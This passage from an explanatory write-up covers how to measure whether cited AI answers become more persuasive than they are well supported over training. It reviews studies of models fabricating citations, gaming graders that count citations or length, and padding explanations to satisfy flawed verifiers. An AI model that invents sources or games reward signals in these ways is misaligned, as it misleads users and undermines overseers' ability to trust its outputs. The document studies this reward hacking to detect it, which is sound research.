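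For the early checkpoint, 80 of the 400 verdicts are wrong, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.20 − 0.01)/400), or 2.2 points. For the late checkpoint, it is 2.5 points. The gap grows by 13 points, with a 95% margin of about 6.5 points either way, and the false approval rate grows by 25 points, with a margin of 9.5. These margins treat the two checkpoints as independent samples. Using the same questions for both usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question tends to be hard for both checkpoints.

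The measured rise in verified support is only 2 points, with a margin of error of 7 points. The results therefore support the weak conclusion that persuasiveness grows faster than verified support, but they don't show whether verified support rose or fell. Measuring that change to within 2 points would take about 4,800 answers per checkpoint.

The gap can also be small when raters make many errors, because it subtracts wrong rejections from wrong approvals. The early checkpoint's 10-point gap comes from 60 wrong approvals and 20 wrong rejections among 400 answers. If raters tossed a coin for each answer instead, they would approve about 100 of the 200 supported answers and 100 of the 200 unsupported ones. The gap would be about zero, even though about half the verdicts would be wrong and the false approval rate would be about 50%.

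The false approval rate can rise even when no answer has become more misleading. Suppose training taught the early policy to find sound evidence for 100 of the 140 unsupported answers that raters had rejected, and changed nothing else. Raters would then wrongly approve 60 of the 100 remaining unsupported answers, so the rate would double to 60%. A developer should therefore also report the number of wrong approvals. In the original example, that number rises from 60 to 106, which finding sound evidence for rejected answers cannot explain.

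### GopherCite's answers, rated twice

Menick and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat misconceptions. Raters using the ordinary GopherCite app marked 59.3% of the answers as both supported and plausible. In a second app, raters saw the same answers without the evidence, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers. They marked only 22.2% as both truthful and informative.

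The two rates differ by 37.1 points. Even if raters approved every truthful and informative answer, they must also have approved answers that were not both truthful and informative. Those approved answers make up at least 37.1% of all answers, or 48% of the answers that failed the truthful-and-informative test.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the drink's advertising slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though it is literally false. Another answer said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

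Menick and colleagues blame both the training data and the format. The instructions to raters mentioned truth, but the data did not cover metaphor, satire or fiction. Raters' comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true, so they may have interpreted "supported" loosely rather than been fooled.

A deeper problem with the format is that GopherCite must quote something, which can put a true answer at a disadvantage when it is too obvious for anyone to write down. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make people grow wings, GopherCite has nothing to quote for the true answer, but it can quote the slogan to support the false one. By contrast, when asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite could quote an article debunking the 10% myth, and it answered correctly.

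The second test measured truth and informativeness instead of verified support, so the 37-point difference is not strictly a support gap. The questions were also unusually misleading. The team rated only one version of GopherCite in both apps, so the result cannot show whether training widened the difference.

### A study of invented citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models at several stages of training the same questions. The models had no search tool and wrote their citations from memory, so the study concerns invented sources, the crudest kind of persuasive evidence. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

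The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine equally. In each subject, 100 questions asked about well-known sources, 100 about real but rarely cited sources, and 100 about sources that do not exist. Twelve checkpoints from three families of open models answered every question. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and versions from three stages of post-training: imitation of good answers, training on preferences and a final stage.

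On questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Part of this rise occurred because the final versions cited sources more often, in 76% to 84% of their answers, compared with 5% to 21% for base models.

Most of the rise in invented citations came before preference training, the stage closest to training on approval, so approval can explain only part of the rise. After imitation training, the odds of an invented citation across all the questions were about 10 times those of the base models. They reached about 17 times after preference training and did not increase further in the final stage.

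### What happened when the prompt asked for sources

Naboulsi also changed the prompt while keeping each model fixed. One version of the prompt asked for at least two citations.

| Models | Invented citations, neutral prompt | Invented citations, prompt asking for sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers do not explain this, because post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points less when a prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources than when it asked for citations. When Naboulsi added three checkpoints, the difference between base and post-trained models fell to 41.5 points. The only base model among them reacted much as the post-trained models did, with fabrication rising from 47.8% to 71.7%.

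Naboulsi tested whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour by building a preference model that used only four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and publications looked. It preferred post-trained answers to base answers in 86% of pairs from a family of models it had not trained on. When both answers had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 52%, close to chance. The preference model therefore relied almost entirely on the number of citations and gained little from how scholarly they looked. No human raters judged these pairs, so the 86% doesn't measure how often people would prefer the post-trained answers.

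### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure sources, which exist but are hard to recall. Naboulsi expected this pattern if training had rewarded fabrication, whereas a model that invents citations only because it cannot recall real ones should treat obscure and nonexistent sources alike.

Fabrication instead rose on all three kinds of question, and the extra rise for obscure sources was not statistically significant. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the preregistered size with twelve checkpoints, and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, which is modest evidence against the predicted pattern.

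Instruction-following, rather than reward exploitation, could explain the main results. Post-training teaches models to do what people ask, so a model that is asked for two citations but cannot look any up may invent them rather than refuse. The comparison with long answers rules out length as the cause, but it does not rule out instruction-following.

Researchers would have to change the reward to separate the explanations. They could train two copies of the same policy on the same questions, one with ordinary raters and one with raters who confirm that every source exists and supports its claim. If fabrication rose equally in both, instruction-following would be the better explanation. The same comparison would improve the four-step test, because a support gap that grows in a single run could come from some other part of training.

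Like that test, Naboulsi's design uses fixed questions and several checkpoints, but it has no human ratings, so it cannot be used to calculate a support gap. It also did not measure cherry-picking. The AI judge that examined doubtful citations never labelled one as a real source used for the wrong claim.

### Following the gap during training

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk logged two rewards throughout a training run on yes-or-no legal questions. The training reward counted citations, legal terms and words. A second score, which did not affect training, gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between the two over a moving window of 128 answers:

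GDM = corr(training reward, true reward)

A correlation of 1 means the training reward and correctness rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation ended at −0.020, while the smoothed training reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7. With 128 answers, chance can produce correlations of about 0.17 in either direction, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation also stayed near zero for much of the run, so the training reward may never have tracked correctness.

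Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. The reward for length encouraged it to fill its 256-token limit, which probably cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model became worse at law.

In the example with 400 answers, the correlation between approval and verified support would fall from 0.61 to 0.44, so approval would still help predict support, but less well than before. Correlation cannot replace the support gap because it is unaffected by errors that shift every score by the same amount. For example, it would not change if raters scored every answer two points too high.

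Sahoo and Shenk tried another warning score, based on how lawyerly an answer looked. It rose to its ceiling along with the training reward because both depended heavily on length. A warning measure for cited answers should therefore not depend on features that raters already reward.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of computer rules had allowed or blocked an action. Software could work out which facts determined each decision, so the true reward could be measured exactly. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra facts. During training, this reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight facts when three had determined the decision. The damage varied across ten repeated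 runs, but in all ten the true score ended lower than under the exact reward.

Before training, the researchers had also estimated how often each reward would prefer the worse of two explanations, which was 21% of the time for the flawed reward. A developer could run a similar check on raters by having experts identify the better-supported answer in each of several hundred pairs. In the earlier standing-desk example, raters who checked 20% of the time would prefer the persuasive passage 58% of the time. A rate above 50% is a warning that selection will favour worse support.

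Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to the full four-step test, but used AI models instead of human experts. They used the same 300 questions in each subject at every checkpoint. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. But the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. A developer who checked only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the decline.

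### When experts disagree or make mistakes

Experts tend to agree when the question is narrow. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators read the full passages behind 100 claims and judged whether the passages supported each claim. They agreed on 94 of them. Neither knew that the study was comparing two systems.

Agreement can be much lower when experts have to weigh several studies. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five clinical experts the same ten trial abstracts for each health claim from Reddit. The experts' agreement score on whether the evidence supported the claims was 0.124, not far above chance. The final round covered only five claims, and 20 of its 25 verdicts were that no abstract was relevant, so the figure is imprecise. Many disagreements came from vague claims, such as one that herbs help with "regulating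 the cycle".

Unclear wording also affected *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), in which 15 researchers judged 80 cited claims. They agreed with an AI evaluator 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. Excluding one system whose claims had confused them raised agreement to 75%. Experts in the four-step test should therefore be able to mark a claim as too vague to judge. Otherwise, a policy that learned to write vaguely could appear to have a smaller support gap.

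Experts can also misjudge clear claims. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Since 120 of the 143 contained planted errors, the specialists must have accepted many false claims.

If experts wrongly passed a fifth of the unsupported answers in the earlier example, the support gap would appear to grow from 0 to 13 points instead of from 10 to 23, which is almost the same growth. But if training made the evidence more convincing to experts too, and they passed two fifths of the late checkpoint's unsupported answers, the gap would appear to grow by only 4 points.

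Accuracy in the *DeepFact* study rose to 90.9% after specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers. But seeing an AI verdict can also sway people. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues found that human labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when people worked alone and 72% when they could see its label. An independent person who re-examined 537 cases agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges, so the extra agreement was not necessarily a mistake. To measure the AI's influence, the developer could have experts record one verdict before seeing any AI output and another afterwards.

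AI judges can also change during a study. Partway through Naboulsi's study, the share of citations that the judge labeled as invented rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had barely changed. The share stayed near 50% even after the judge resumed its earlier level of checking. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, but it could have if the judge had evaluated the checkpoints in order.

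### What the checks would cost

Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert hours to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking 4,000 claims (two checkpoints, 400 answers each, five claims per answer) would take about 1,700 hours. Their AI checker cost $1.16 per claim, or $4,640 for 4,000 claims, and was 83.4% accurate.

A developer could use an AI judge for most answers and have experts judge a random sample to measure its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct the estimate and widen its margin to allow for the limited size of the expert sample. If the judge passes a share s of supported answers and a share u of unsupported ones, then

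true support rate = (share passed − u) / (s − u)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of supported answers (s), 20% of unsupported answers (u) and 59% of the late checkpoint's answers. The corrected support rate is then (0.59 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 52%.

The developer has to repeat the expert sample at each checkpoint, because training may select for answers that the judge misgrades. If u had risen to 30% by the late checkpoint while actual support stayed at 52%, the judge would pass about 64% of the answers. A correction based on the old error rates would put support at 58%.

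Checking several claims from the same answer gives less information than checking the same number of independent claims, because claims in the same answer often share sources and mistakes. If the correlation between such claims were 0.3, checking 2,000 claims, five from each of 400 answers, would give about as much information as checking 900 independent claims.

### What counts as the full evidence pool

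The measured gap depends on where the experts look, since the cited pages alone cannot reveal what the policy left out. With the late checkpoint's 75% approval rate, the results might be:

| Evidence the experts examine | Answers they find supported | Support gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages only | 280 (70%) | 5 points |
| Every page the policy opened | 232 (58%) | 17 points |
| Cited pages and an independent search | 208 (52%) | 23 points |

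The policy's own search log is easy to examine and can show contrary evidence that the policy opened but left out of its answer. If the policy searched only for favourable results, the log won't contain the evidence it missed, but an independent search can find it. Experts who search for longer will find more, so the developer has to set the time and tools for this search in advance.

One practical approach is for experts to build an evidence pool for each question before training starts. They would collect the main studies and known objections, save copies, and use them to judge every checkpoint. If a checkpoint later found another relevant source, they would add it to the pool and reconsider earlier answers to that question. This would hold all checkpoints to the same standard without requiring a full search for each one.

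Some sources will remain inaccessible. When Naboulsi used the AI judge to re-examine 6,852 citations, 2.7% remained unsettled, and the judge's output listed blocked website access in almost a quarter of those cases. Counting answers that depend on inaccessible sources as unsupported would exaggerate the gap, while leaving them out could hide a policy's tendency to cite sources that nobody can open. A developer can report a range instead. If experts could not reach the deciding source for 20 of the 192 answers counted as unsupported at the late checkpoint, verified support would lie between 52% and 57%, and the support gap between 18 and 23 points.
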